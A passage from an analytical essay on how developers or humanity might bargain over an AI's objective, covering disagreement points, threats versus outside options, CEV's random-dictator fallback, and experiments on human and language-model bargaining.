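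Diffractor blames the condition that gaining a strategy never lowers a party's value. Applying the proof to the running example shows why. Suppose an accident that nobody could have prevented leaves A with no choice but to sabotage B if the talks fail. B might then reasonably agree to give A 0.80. If A now gains the option of leaving quietly, the condition prevents A's value from falling, so A still gets 0.80. But B may be willing to give that much to a party that can't avoid doing harm and not to one that can.

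Diffractor proposes keeping the equal split of the gains but changing the fallback from which the gains are measured. The fallback must be an equilibrium, in which each party's action is its best response to what the other would do if the talks really failed. A party then can't choose a fallback just because the other side hates it. A would rather leave than carry out the sabotage, so the fallbacks are 0.4 and 0.1, and A gets 0.65.

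Diffractor uses *correlated equilibria*, in which the parties can base their actions on a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, and neither would gain by acting differently. These are easier to compute than ordinary equilibria. They also let the parties take turns getting their way, which matters in a game like the following one.

Suppose that, without an agreement, two equally strong developers must each decide whether to race ahead or hold back. An agreement would be worth 1 in total.

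| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 0.3, B 0.3 | A 0.1, B 0.5 |
| A races | A 0.5, B 0.1 | A 0, B 0 |

A should race if B is going to hold back, and hold back if B is going to race. So "A races and B holds back" is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. If the fallback is that A races, the gap is 0.4 and A gets 0.70 of the weight. If it is that B races, A gets 0.30. If they would toss a coin to decide who races, each gets 0.50. Any share between 0.30 and 0.70 is possible, and the method doesn't determine which is right. The CoCo value gives a single answer, 0.50, but it relies on both developers threatening to race and ruin each other.

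The method also gives up the condition about extra strategies. Suppose A has signed contracts that force it to race. B's best response is to hold back, and A gets 0.70. If A later finds a way to slow down, B can ask it to do so half the time, and A's share may fall to 0.50. Diffractor accepts this, comparing A to a driver in a game of chicken whose car never had a steering wheel. It is reasonable to swerve for such a driver. But a driver who knows this has a reason to remove the steering wheel before the game, so in protecting against threats of sabotage, the method has given developers a reason to sign contracts they can't get out of.

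A reader of Diffractor's post raised a related objection: a party that can choose its whole policy in advance might sensibly commit to racing if the talks fail because this gets it a better deal, and then its harsh fallback is not a bluff. One alternative in the comments is to use what actually happens when negotiations break down as the fallback. That would be hard to measure, since nobody sees how the conflicts they avoided would have turned out.

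Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"), does single out one division when parties can pay each other. It depends on how much each party could extract if it moved first and then paid the other just enough to cooperate. The most the first mover could extract is the largest total still available after its move, minus the most the other party could then get by acting only in its own interest. Each party receives half the overall total, adjusted by half the difference between what the two could extract, with the adjustment favoring the party that could extract more.

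Suppose A has a button that destroys 0.4 of B's payoff whatever B does. Pressing it lowers both the available total and what B could get for itself by 0.4. A can extract no more than before, so the button doesn't increase A's payoff. Under the CoCo value, the same button would increase A's payoff by 0.20.

The protection is weaker if A can make the harm happen only when B refuses, as in A's original threat of sabotage. The harm then makes refusing worse for B without reducing what the two could get by agreeing, so A can extract more. But A's gain depends on how much it could hope to get from B and, unlike under the CoCo value, doesn't grow without limit as the damage gets worse.

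The ROSE value can also leave people who have made no threats with very little. A reader gave the example of a baker who has already baked a loaf and can only sell it to one customer or throw it away. The customer needs to pay only a cent more than the baker would get by throwing it away. The baker can avoid this by agreeing on a price before buying the flour, and a developer whose work is useful only to its partner would be wise to agree on terms before starting.

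### Where a fair agreement should start

Diffractor's fallbacks are actions the parties would really take, but these can still be unfair. For example, A would steal B's data if that made A's own AI more valuable. To exclude such fallbacks, we need a view about what parties are entitled to use in bargaining.

The philosopher John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. His objection covers other advantages too. In *Justice as Fairness*, he lists political power, wealth and native endowments alongside threat advantage, and denies that any of them is "the basis of political justice" (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). On this view, A's chips and talented staff give it no better claim to extra weight than its ability to corrupt B's data does.

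Rawls starts from an equal division instead, which gives A and B 0.50 each. He allows inequality when it makes the worse-off party as well off as possible. Suppose A will assign its best researchers only in return for extra weight, and their work would make the AI more valuable, so that A gets the equivalent of 0.65 and B gets 0.55. Rawls could accept this if no other arrangement would give B more. A gets its 0.65 because B benefits, and being able to leave would not by itself entitle A to that amount.

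The moral premise is that the parties meet as free and equal, and that luck and past advantages should not shape the terms between them. Rawls applied it to the basic institutions of a society. Two companies building an AI to run their warehouses may reasonably think the premise is irrelevant to them. It is much more relevant if the AI will make decisions for a whole population, because the AI's objective would then work rather like a constitution.

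It also gives a strong party little reason to join. If A's own AI were worth 0.6 to A, A would do better to leave than to accept an equal split, and B would be left with 0.1. We could still say that A ought to accept, but not that accepting would be in A's interest.

David Gauthier tried to close this gap in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) by deriving morality from what self-interested people would agree to. As Lehning (1990) explains in *Right constraints?*, each person starts with what they could get without cooperating, and they bargain only over what cooperation adds. Rawls had thought it made no sense to estimate how well people would do outside their society. The estimate is easier for A and B, since we can ask what each would have built alone.

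However, Gauthier doesn't let people count everything they could get without cooperating. He adapted a condition from John Locke, the *Lockean proviso*, which "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". A worsens B's situation if B ends up worse off than B could have expected in A's absence. Merely failing to help B therefore doesn't violate the proviso.

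If A had never existed, B would have had 0.1 from working alone. Sabotage would push B down to −0.3, so A can't use it as a starting point for bargaining. A can use building its own AI, because that relies on A's own abilities and would be possible in a world without B. The fallbacks are therefore 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. Gauthier's own rule for dividing the gains compares what each party gets with the most it could have hoped for, but in this simple case it also splits them equally, so A gets 0.65.

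The proviso also helps distinguish the two chip purchases that leave B equally short. A developer that buys chips for training would gain from them even if B didn't exist. One that buys chips only to keep them from B gains because B goes without, so it improves its own position by worsening B's. We can tell the purchases apart by asking whether each would have been worth making if B didn't exist, which doesn't require guessing at anyone's motives.

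Side effects are harder to handle. Suppose B could have made 0.2 alone in a world without A, but makes only 0.1 because A's rival AI takes some of its customers. Gauthier requires people to fully compensate others for the costs they impose. If A therefore owes B 0.1, the fallbacks become 0.3 and 0.2, and A's share drops to 0.55. A could answer that it would have built the same AI if B had never existed, so it isn't benefiting from B's loss. Whether losing customers to a competitor counts as a cost that A imposes on B is a moral question, and A and B may well disagree about it.

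Gauthier assumes that people are entitled to use their own powers and to keep what they make with them, provided they don't take advantage of anyone. He considers the differences between people's abilities "in no way arbitrary". Rawls would say that A did little to deserve many of its advantages. Lehning objects that Gauthier bases morality on agreement, yet nobody has agreed to this starting point, on which everything later depends. He suggests two agreements, one about rights and one about dividing the gains. Developers could similarly decide which fallbacks will count before they know who will have the most chips.

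Another objection, from Paul Viminitz, is that Gauthier should compare an agreement with no agreement, rather than with no interaction. If the talks fail, A still has its chips, its staff and its access to B's data, and B has to take that into account when deciding whether to sign. If B rejects 0.20 because it would have had 0.35 in a fairer negotiation, it could still end up with −0.3.

On this comparison, A's share depends on what A would actually do without a deal. If A would leave quietly, the fallbacks are 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, and A gets 0.65, the same as under the proviso. If A has committed itself to sabotage, the fallbacks are 0.3 and −0.3, and A gets 0.80. The only normative premise is that B has reason to accept whatever beats its real alternative. I think this is right as advice to B, at least if B's answer can't affect what A does. But it doesn't show that A was entitled to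 make B's alternative so bad. Justifying the 0.80 this way also requires assuming that people owe each other only what they have agreed to.

Gauthier's defence is that people who can recognise a predator will refuse to cooperate with it, so a party benefits from being the sort that respects the proviso. This is close to the refusal test, and it depends on how much the predator would lose from a refusal. In the running example, A would get 0.40 instead of 0.65 if B refused, which gives A a good reason to respect the proviso. If A's own AI were worth 0.9 to it and B could build nothing alone, A could expect 0.95 from a deal and would lose only 0.05 if B refused.

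## Thought experiments about AI built to serve everyone

Refusing to cooperate with a predator works only if the predator wants cooperation more than it wants to do harm. Some people may want to do harm for its own sake, and one well-known plan for an AI that serves all of humanity would give them a lot of bargaining power.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, as a goal for an AI far more capable than any human. He explains the idea in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* with an example. Someone asks a friend for orange juice, but there is only lemonade in the fridge. The friend brings lemonade, because that is what the person would want if they knew what was in the fridge. Similarly, an AI following CEV would work out what everyone alive would want if they knew everything it knew, had considered all the arguments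 and understood themselves perfectly. It would then act on whatever most of them would agree about. It might stop anyone from turning humanity into paperclips, but it would not interfere with people's choice of pizza toppings.

Yudkowsky thinks CEV is much too difficult a goal for the first advanced AI. He hopes people who disagree about what is right could still agree to use it later, as long as nobody yet knows what it will recommend. CEV would then be an AI goal reached by bargaining among about 8 billion people.

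### A parliament with a lottery behind it

Yudkowsky borrowed a *parliamentary model* to handle disagreements that might remain after people had thought everything through. Bostrom (2009) had suggested the model in *Moral uncertainty* to work out how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote. Suppose someone gives egoism a 90 per cent chance of being true and utilitarianism 10 per cent. Bostrom thinks this person might live selfishly but donate some income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on other issues to get this.

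Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. The option with the most votes actually wins, but the delegates don't know that. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed this version in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They expect even a large majority to make concessions, so that no delegate votes for an option the majority would hate. They also argue that a theory can't gain overall influence just by treating everything as enormously important, because its number of delegates depends only on its probability.

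In the version for CEV, the delegates represent people instead of theories. A delegate who can't reach a deal votes for whatever their person wants most, and acts as if that vote has a one in 8 billion chance of winning. The disagreement point is therefore a *random dictator*, a person picked at random who decides what the AI does. Newberry and Ord avoid that name for their own voting rule because they expect delegates to compromise before voting, but the compromise depends on what each delegate expects to happen without one.

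Yudkowsky liked that a few people with strong feelings could outweigh many with weak ones. Vegans, for example, wouldn't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals, because most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world of plenty.

### What one fanatic could demand

Thomas Cederborg, who studies what could go wrong if an AI successfully pursued the goal its designers chose, noticed that the same feature rewards people who want to hurt others. He imagines a few fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and think the AI has a moral duty to punish heretics as severely as it can. Any of them would carry out the punishment as dictator, so they aren't bluffing to get a better deal.

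Suppose there are 8 billion people and only one of them is a fanatic. Anyone else would use the AI to create a good future worth 100 to each heretic, where zero is a world without the AI. The worst punishment the AI could devise is worth −10¹², or minus a trillion. The fanatic's chance of becoming dictator is one in 8 billion, so the expected cost of the punishment to each heretic is

10¹² / (8 × 10⁹) = 125

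The lottery will almost certainly produce the good future, so its value to a heretic is about 100 − 125 = −25. A heretic would accept any deal worth more than that. Eight billion people could therefore agree to a future that is worse for each of them than having no AI, in order to satisfy one person.

The worst deal the heretics would accept is −25, but they might get a better one. If the fanatic would be almost as happy with a mild punishment as with the worst one, he has a reason to settle too, since his fallback is only a one in 8 billion chance of getting his way. The outcome then depends on how we count the bargainers. If the heretics bargain as one party and meet him halfway between 100 and −25, they get 37.5. If Nash's product includes a separate gain for each heretic, the fanatic's gain is one factor among 8 billion, and the heretics keep almost all of the 100. But a fanatic who wants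 every further degree of punishment as much as the last would prefer the lottery to anything milder than −25. Cederborg assumes that fanatics could push the heretics close to their limit.

Fanatics could also divide their victims. In another of Cederborg's cases, half of the heretics are willing to convert. The fanatics agree to spare this half if they vote to punish the other, which is the converts' only sure way to escape punishment.

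Yudkowsky accepted the objection and added a note about it to the Arbital page in 2023. In his example, 1 per cent of people would sincerely prefer to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If Heaven is worth 100 and Hell −10,000, the random-dictator lottery is worth 99 − 100 = −1 to everyone else. They would do better to hand over the whole future in return for being left alone, which is worth 0. Yudkowsky calls this a "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator". He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

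### Would the fanatic have less power in practice?

Some readers objected to the trillion because they think people's preferences are bounded, meaning there is a limit to how bad any outcome can be for someone. Close to that limit, making an outcome worse hardly matters, so the heretics would gain little by accepting a horrible deal to avoid a slightly more horrible one. The following table shows how such a limit would affect the example.

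| Share of people who are fanatics | Worst possible punishment | What the lottery is worth to a heretic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 billion | −10¹² | −25 |
| 1 in 8 billion | −10,000 | Almost exactly 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −10,000 | 89.9 |
| 1 in 100 | −10,000 | −1 |

A limit of −10,000 leaves a single fanatic with almost no power, but fanatics who make up 1 per cent of the population could still demand everything. Cederborg made much the same reply, arguing that if one person in a hundred or a thousand is a fanatic, the probability that worries the heretics is not negligible. He also doubts that a punishment the heretics could accept would be nearly as bad as the worst that a very capable AI could invent.

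Another reader expected that there would be no fanatics. CEV uses the preferences people would have after reflection, and people who now believe in eternal torture might change their minds. Most of them could well do so. But the parliament would still give the largest advantage to anyone who didn't, and the designers would have to know in advance that no such person existed.

The advantage doesn't depend on religion or visions of hell either. Someone who wants everyone else to suffer a little can ask for a small bonus, such as an above-average share of resources, in exchange for giving up that wish. The more suffering they want, the larger the bonus they can ask for.

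Removing the lottery would take this power away, but Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that the result would be just as dangerous. Any united group with 51 per cent of the votes could have the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible, even if its members only thought this would be "sort of nice". In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war would deter a majority that cared so little, but a powerful enough AI would remove that risk.

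Cederborg also explains why the problem was easy to miss. A moral theory could in principle require the AI to hurt another theory, though people who are unsure about ethics rarely take such a theory seriously. But among billions of people, some will certainly want to hurt others. The parliament may therefore be a reasonable way for one person to weigh moral theories but a terrible way for humanity to decide what an AI should do.

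### Sincere harm and the tests for extortion

The fanatic would gain by carrying out the punishment, whereas A in the running example would lose by carrying out its threat of sabotage. This difference changes the result of several tests.

| Test | A's threat of sabotage | The fanatic's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Would the proposer want the harm for its own sake? | No, so it fails the purpose test | Yes, so it passes |
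| Would the recipient gain from being known to refuse? | Yes, so it is extortion | No, so it is trade |
| Would the harm happen if talks really failed? | No, so Diffractor's method leaves it out | Yes, if the lottery picks the fanatic |
| Does the harm leave the recipient with less than they are owed? | Yes, so it is a threat | Yes, so it is a threat |

If the heretics had a reputation for refusing every such deal, the fanatic would still vote for the punishment, leaving them with −25. They do better by accepting the deal, so the demand is not extortion by the refusal test. A moralized baseline rules out the demand, as most people would expect, because the heretics have a right not to be tortured whatever the fanatic's motives. Gauthier's proviso also rules it out, since the fanatic gains only by making other people worse off than they would be in his absence.

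This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to recognise illegitimate threats from strategy alone. The heretics would still do well to follow the refusal test, because they should make concessions once the lottery is the fallback. But the designers chose that fallback. A can corrupt B's data without a mediator's permission, whereas no fanatic today can torture 8 billion people. He would get that power, or the prospect of it, from the parliament's rules. If the designers never offered it to him, he could not demand concessions for giving it up.

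### No AI as the fallback

The researcher known as Davidad suggested a different fallback in a discussion of his post *A list of core AI safety problems*. The random dictator could choose only among *Pareto improvements* on a world with no superintelligence, meaning changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off. In the example, every heretic would be guaranteed at least 0, so the fanatic couldn't demand anything from them in exchange for sparing them. This baseline also seems purely factual, since it requires only an estimate of how each person's life would go without the AI.

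Cederborg replied that there might be no Pareto improvements to choose from. He imagines two fanatics, Gregg and Jeff, who disagree about who the heretics are. Everyone on Earth is a heretic to at least one of them, and neither can tolerate an AI that lets heretics go unpunished. If the AI improves anyone's life, Gregg or Jeff will consider the world worse than before and block the change.

A reader thought the fanatics might accept compensation, and gave an example. Nine heretics and one fanatic have a button that can produce twenty cakes. The fanatic likes cake, but every cake that goes to a heretic bothers him as much as a cake of his own would please him. If all ten people got two cakes, he would gain 2 and lose 18, so he would block an equal split. If he got eleven and each heretic got one, he would gain 11 and lose 9, and everyone would be better off than with no cake. A deal is therefore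 possible, but the fanatic gets more than half of the cakes because of his hostility.

Compensation no longer works if Gregg and Jeff, who consider each other heretics, have these preferences. A cake for Gregg pleases him as much as it bothers Jeff, and vice versa, so giving either of them cake doesn't change their combined score. A cake for anybody else bothers at least one of them and pleases neither, which makes their combined score negative. Since no number of cakes for Gregg and Jeff can offset this, at least one of them ends up worse off, and two people out of 8 billion can block everything.

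Having no AI is much better than being tortured, so this fallback fails less badly than the lottery. But it also gives power to people with hostile preferences, and it protects only those whose agreement the rules require. Cederborg considers a bargain between Bob, who wants half of humanity punished as heretics, and Dave, an altruist who wants the average life to go well. Both might prefer a world in which that half suffers terribly and everyone else does wonderfully, which would make it a Pareto improvement for the two of them. The same could happen if two developers agreed on an AI's objective without consulting the people it would affect.

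An obvious fix is to say that Gregg isn't worse off, in the sense that matters, when his neighbour eats cake. We would then compare how each person's own life goes and ignore what they want to happen to others. Most people would find this reasonable, but it is a moral judgment about which preferences give someone grounds for complaint, so the baseline no longer rests on facts alone.

Cederborg's own proposal makes a similar judgment. The AI would take account of a preference about Steve only if the preference expressed concern for Steve's wellbeing or if Steve would approve of the AI doing so. Nobody could then bargain by offering to drop a wish to see Steve suffer. Cederborg says that a safe AI of this kind must give people some such influence over preferences about themselves, though this is far from sufficient. He admits that the proposal has many unclear cases. For example, if someone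 wants to live in a town without a casino, it is hard to say whether that preference is about the town or about the gamblers.

Yudkowsky had described another filter on the Arbital page, to address the worry that perhaps 90 per cent of people, even after reflection, would happily live as masters of artificial people who suffer. He suggests letting those who contributed to the project approve or reject the result of everyone's CEV. If they reject it, the AI recalculates without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore the welfare of others if given unchecked power. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down. The recalculation would presumably remove the fanatic's wish for punishment. He could hardly complain that others had excluded him without his consent, since he would have done worse to them.

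Only the contributors would have the outside option of refusing to run the AI. Yudkowsky justifies this by saying that fairness doesn't oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built. A commenter on the page wanted to give such options more weight. The commenter argued that to avoid a conflict over AI, we should give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect, and that equal votes would massively reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. The outside options of powerful people therefore matter even for a plan to serve everyone equally, unless somebody can make them accept less than they could get by leaving.

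### Threats between moral views

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether people with different moral views could bargain their way to a very good future. They see large potential gains. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

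Threats could cancel these gains. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he pays, he will probably consider the world worse than if Alice had never been involved. If people with better values are less willing to make threats, they could lose most of their resources this way even if nobody carries out a threat.

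Threats that people do carry out could be far worse. Suppose that, on some moral view, spending resources on the worst things does 100 times as much harm as spending the same resources on the best things does good. If 1 per cent of resources go towards carrying out threats and 99 per cent towards the best things, the total value is 99 − 100 = −1.

Bounded values don't always help here. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a few executed threats would leave a mostly great future within reach if a view adds good and bad things together and doesn't weigh the bad ones very heavily. But a view might add them up separately, with one limit on the total good and another on the total bad. A civilisation spread over many galaxies could reach both limits, even if it devoted only a small fraction of its resources to harm. If the limits were equal, the future would be worth nothing overall. So a bound that protects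 the heretics from a one in 8 billion risk may not protect anyone from executed threats.

Unlike the fanatic, Alice does not want to hurt animals for its own sake. If she knew that Bob never gave in, she would have no reason to threaten him, so her proposal counts as extortion under the refusal test. But refusing is riskier when the threatened harm is severe. If A's sabotage left B with −0.3, B would do better to refuse only if the chance that A would carry it out anyway was below about 23 per cent. If it left B with −100, that chance would have to be below about 0.15 per cent.

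Alice might also change her own desires to become more like the fanatic. In a summary of the essay, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill warns that groups might modify themselves or make binding commitments to produce what others hate unless they are paid. If Alice changed her desires before the bargaining began, she would be sincere during it. The refusal test would then find extortion only if we applied it to her earlier decision, as with a developer that builds up leverage years in advance.

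Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that we should try hard to prevent such threats, even at some cost. They aren't sure that all the parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last. People who expected to profit from threats would have little reason to accept it, and the others would still need to agree on what counts as a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill say little about how to settle that, and acknowledge that they haven't looked into threats in depth.

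### When it is harmless to disagree

All of these proposals assume that very many people must agree on one AI or on how to divide one future. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that this is the wrong aim, because no developer who could realistically build an impartially benevolent AI has an incentive to do so, and any attempt would concentrate a dangerous amount of power. They would prefer many AI systems with different roles, each following standards that the people concerned have negotiated. For example, self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would help its user without harming others. They call this approach *contractualist*, after theories that base morality on what people could agree to.

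People might also fail to agree on these standards, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is less worrying than it sounds. We could use the standards that people *would* agree to if they negotiated. But to work out what those are, we need to assume a disagreement point, and we again have to decide whether it includes threats.

Their other answer is that disagreement often does little harm. If an AI hardly affects outsiders, each party can run its own system and lose only the benefits of cooperation. In the running example, A and B would give up a joint gain of 0.5 by working separately, but neither would harm the other. Disagreement becomes dangerous when the systems seriously harm other people, because it could lead to a destructive conflict or let some operators benefit by harming others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that the parties would at least negotiate minimal safety standards to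 avoid the worst outcomes.

A fanatic with his own AI would be harmless if it couldn't affect anyone else. If it could, the heretics would need defences or enforceable laws. Without these, they would have reason to make concessions in return for his promise to use it peacefully. Gregg might add that the AI systems serving his neighbours harm him by making them happy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't settle exactly what makes an agreement fair, but they lean towards standards that nobody could reasonably reject. On that view Gregg has no veto, because wanting his neighbours to suffer isn't a reasonable ground for rejecting an agreement.

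## Experiments on outside options and threats, with people and with language models

Much of the argument about A and B depends on predictions about behaviour. Nash's formula gives A 0.65 of the weight because A can build its own AI, while the outside option principle gives A 0.50. Both assume that B will settle for a small share if it would do worse alone. Economists can test these predictions by letting people bargain over real money, and psychologists can ask whether people think the results are fair.

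### How fallbacks change what people get

The early laboratory results were mixed. The outside option principle succeeded in the tests by Binmore and colleagues, which is some evidence for the 0.50. But Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the outside options, the costs of delay, the chances of breakdown and who moved first, and their results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. People without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and people with one seemed to expect this. The theory still had some predictive value, since behaviour differed more between games when the predictions did.

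Both experiments tested options that some bargainers had and others lacked. In *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) recruited 240 economics and business students in Bilbao and had them divide 100 tokens in groups of three. A randomly chosen member proposed a division and all three voted on it. If the proposal failed, there was a one in three chance that the talks broke down and each member received a fixed fallback. Otherwise the group tried again. Half of the students needed unanimous agreement. The other half needed only a majority, so two members could agree on a deal and leave the third out. Each student played 30 games and received €0.30 per token for one of them.

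Under unanimity, theory predicts that each member will get their fallback plus an equal share of the remainder, as in Nash's formula. If the fallbacks are 0, 0 and 60, the group has 40 tokens left to share, so the third member should get about 73. Under majority rule, a high fallback should be a handicap. The proposer needs only one more vote and will seek it from the member who will accept the fewest tokens, and a member who would get more if talks fail will demand more to agree.

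| Fallbacks | Voting rule | First proposals that passed | Predicted average payoffs | Actual average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40 | Unanimity | 30% | 13, 33, 53 | 12.5, 27.0, 44.2 |
| 0, 20, 40 | Majority | 78% | 43, 34, 24 | 32.5, 32.4, 30.4 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Unanimity | 38% | 13, 13, 73 | 12.3, 12.3, 58.7 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Majority | 79% | 38, 38, 25 | 33.1, 33.1, 28.5 |

Under unanimity, the member with the best fallback got the most, but less than the theory predicts. In the games with fallbacks of 0, 0 and 60, the strong member averaged 58.7 tokens, slightly less than they would have received from an immediate breakdown. The other two members would get nothing from a breakdown, yet they often voted against deals that favoured the strong member. When strong members made proposals, they most often asked for 70 tokens and offered the others 15 each. Only 30 per cent of these proposals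 passed.

On average, members with no fallback who cast the only vote against a proposal ended up with substantially less than they had turned down. They couldn't easily have been building a reputation either, because the groups changed after every game. Perhaps they disliked unequal offers or made mistakes. Miller and colleagues point out that members lose less by mistakenly refusing under unanimity, because everyone gains less from agreeing. Even when all three members had a fallback of 20, only 46 per cent of first proposals passed under unanimity, compared with 77 per cent under majority rule. A developer in A's position therefore can't count on B to accept 0.35 just because B would get 0.10 alone.

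As predicted, majority rule often led proposers to exclude the strong member. With fallbacks of 0, 0 and 60, a proposer with no fallback offered tokens only to the other weak member 59 per cent of the time, and only to the strong member 6 per cent of the time. The strong member's loss was smaller than predicted, and in the games with fallbacks of 0, 20 and 40 the difference in average payoffs wasn't statistically significant.

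Deciding on an AI's objective by majority vote wouldn't by itself prevent developers' outside options from affecting it. The strong member in the last row of the table got only 28.5 tokens, less than half of the 60 that a breakdown would have paid, but the students in that experiment couldn't leave. A developer that could build its own AI would leave a consortium that treated it this way, unless it had bound itself to stay.

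Miller and colleagues suggest a different drawback of unanimity, that it may encourage members to act tough because a high fallback is an advantage. In their experiment everyone knew the fallbacks, but if B couldn't check A's, A might exaggerate how well it could do alone.

In these games, the experimenters assigned the fallbacks, and no player could lower another's. The games can show how a good fallback changes a deal, but not whether people would respond the same way to a threat of sabotage.

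### What people consider fair

*Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power* (Le Pargneux and Cushman, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments, with 3,025 people in the United States, on whether bystanders approve when the party in the stronger position gets the better deal. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. To get both back, one has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Sam is in the stronger position because he loses less if neither climbs down.

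In the first experiment, 386 people read seven stories like this and rated how morally appropriate it would be for one character to ask the other to do the unpleasant job. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 60 when the stronger party made the request and 42 when the weaker party did. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary) and was clear in six of the seven stories.

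In a second experiment, 366 people rated flat refusals to do the job, which left the other character to do it. Refusals averaged 53 for the stronger party and 32 for the weaker, a difference of 0.81 standard deviations. The largest difference came from a story about two colleagues who need a client's signature before the client's flight leaves. One will get a $100,000 bonus if the deal goes through, and the other will get nothing extra. People rated refusing to rush to the airport at 69 for the colleague without a bonus and 21 for the one with the bonus.

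These results seem to support letting A use its outside option. But people might also think that whoever gains most from a joint project should do most of the work. The colleague with the bonus is being paid $100,000 for the deal, so it seems fair for him to take the taxi. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a party with a worse fallback always gains more from the same agreement.

For the same reason, changing the source of the advantage doesn't fully solve the problem. In a later experiment, the stronger party had better alternatives instead of less at stake. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes a story in which Brian has more potential business partners than George. People thought it appropriate for Brian to put less effort into their deal for the same benefits. Brian's position is closer to A's, but George still gains more from the deal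 than Brian does.

The size of the advantage made very little difference to people's judgments. Le Pargneux and Cushman gave 754 people versions of the original stories in which the weaker party refused to do the job and the bonus was $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000. The average rating for refusing was 32.8 when the weaker party had least to lose and 31.3 when he had most, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. By contrast, Nash's formula gives a party more weight whenever its fallback improves.

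However, only one person can climb down the well, so the stories can't show how unequal a division people would accept. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman asked people for the morally best way to split a fixed amount (*How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, 2025). In one study the two parties negotiated over a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and in another they could trade with somebody else instead. Most people favoured the party in the stronger position, and classic bargaining models predicted their answers precisely.

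When the money was a donation, people instead favoured an equal split or a larger share for the disadvantaged party. *Hard bargains and even splits* reports the same reversal across several cultures. Gauthier lets people bargain from what they could do alone, whereas Rawls starts from equality. Given these results, the same person might side with Gauthier when two companies trade and with Rawls when someone hands out a benefit.

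An agreement about an AI's objective could look like a trade if the AI will run two companies' warehouses, and more like a donation if it will serve a whole population. A survey about "fair AI bargains" could therefore get different answers depending on its description of the project.

Even if most people approved of A's 0.65, they could be wrong. Le Pargneux and Cushman worry that letting stronger parties do less makes existing inequalities worse, and conclude that "combating inequality may require going against some of our moral intuitions". A mediator who used popular judgments to set the disagreement point would risk building a bias toward stronger parties into the AI.

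The stories also don't cover the distinction between leaving and sabotage, because Frank and Sam both dropped their things by accident. To find out whether people treat a threat differently from an ordinary advantage, we would need a version in which Sam threw Frank's ring down the well to make Frank do the dirty work.

Participants also weren't asked whether anybody was coerced. They could think Sam's request was appropriate without having any view about whether it forced Frank to back down. So these experiments don't settle whether people decide what is coercive by first deciding what is wrong, as Wertheimer's theory might lead us to expect. One could test this with Garnett's two pharmacists, who both charge for medicine that only one of them has a duty to provide for free. If people said that only the customer of the pharmacist with the duty was forced to pay, this would suggest that the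 duty affects their judgments of coercion.

### How language models bargain

Developers might have AI agents negotiate for them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared people with two kinds of AI agent in a game of trading coloured chips. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player privately valued the other colours at between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip. Players in groups of three took turns proposing trades, and anyone could refuse a trade and keep their chips.

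After 216 people had played the game, the researchers gave the same starting positions to groups of language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro). They also tested *Bayesian agents*, programs written for the game that estimate what other players want based on which trades those players accept and refuse.

The Bayesian agents made the most money. They asked for more chips than they gave, and their offers were often refused. In the simplest game they achieved 74 per cent of the possible gains. GPT-4o did about as well as people, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

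GPT-4o bargained differently despite its similar score. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. Both language models were much more willing to concede, sometimes offering five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have lost them money. Other players seldom refused these trades. Prompting the models to consider several proposals before choosing one did not significantly increase their gains.

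Both models date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models would behave. But the comparison shows why a developer should examine how its AI negotiator bargains as well as its average results. An agent that concedes too easily could waste a good outside option, and other parties might learn to threaten it. Qian and colleagues didn't test this, since players in their game couldn't damage each other's chips or start with a better outside option.

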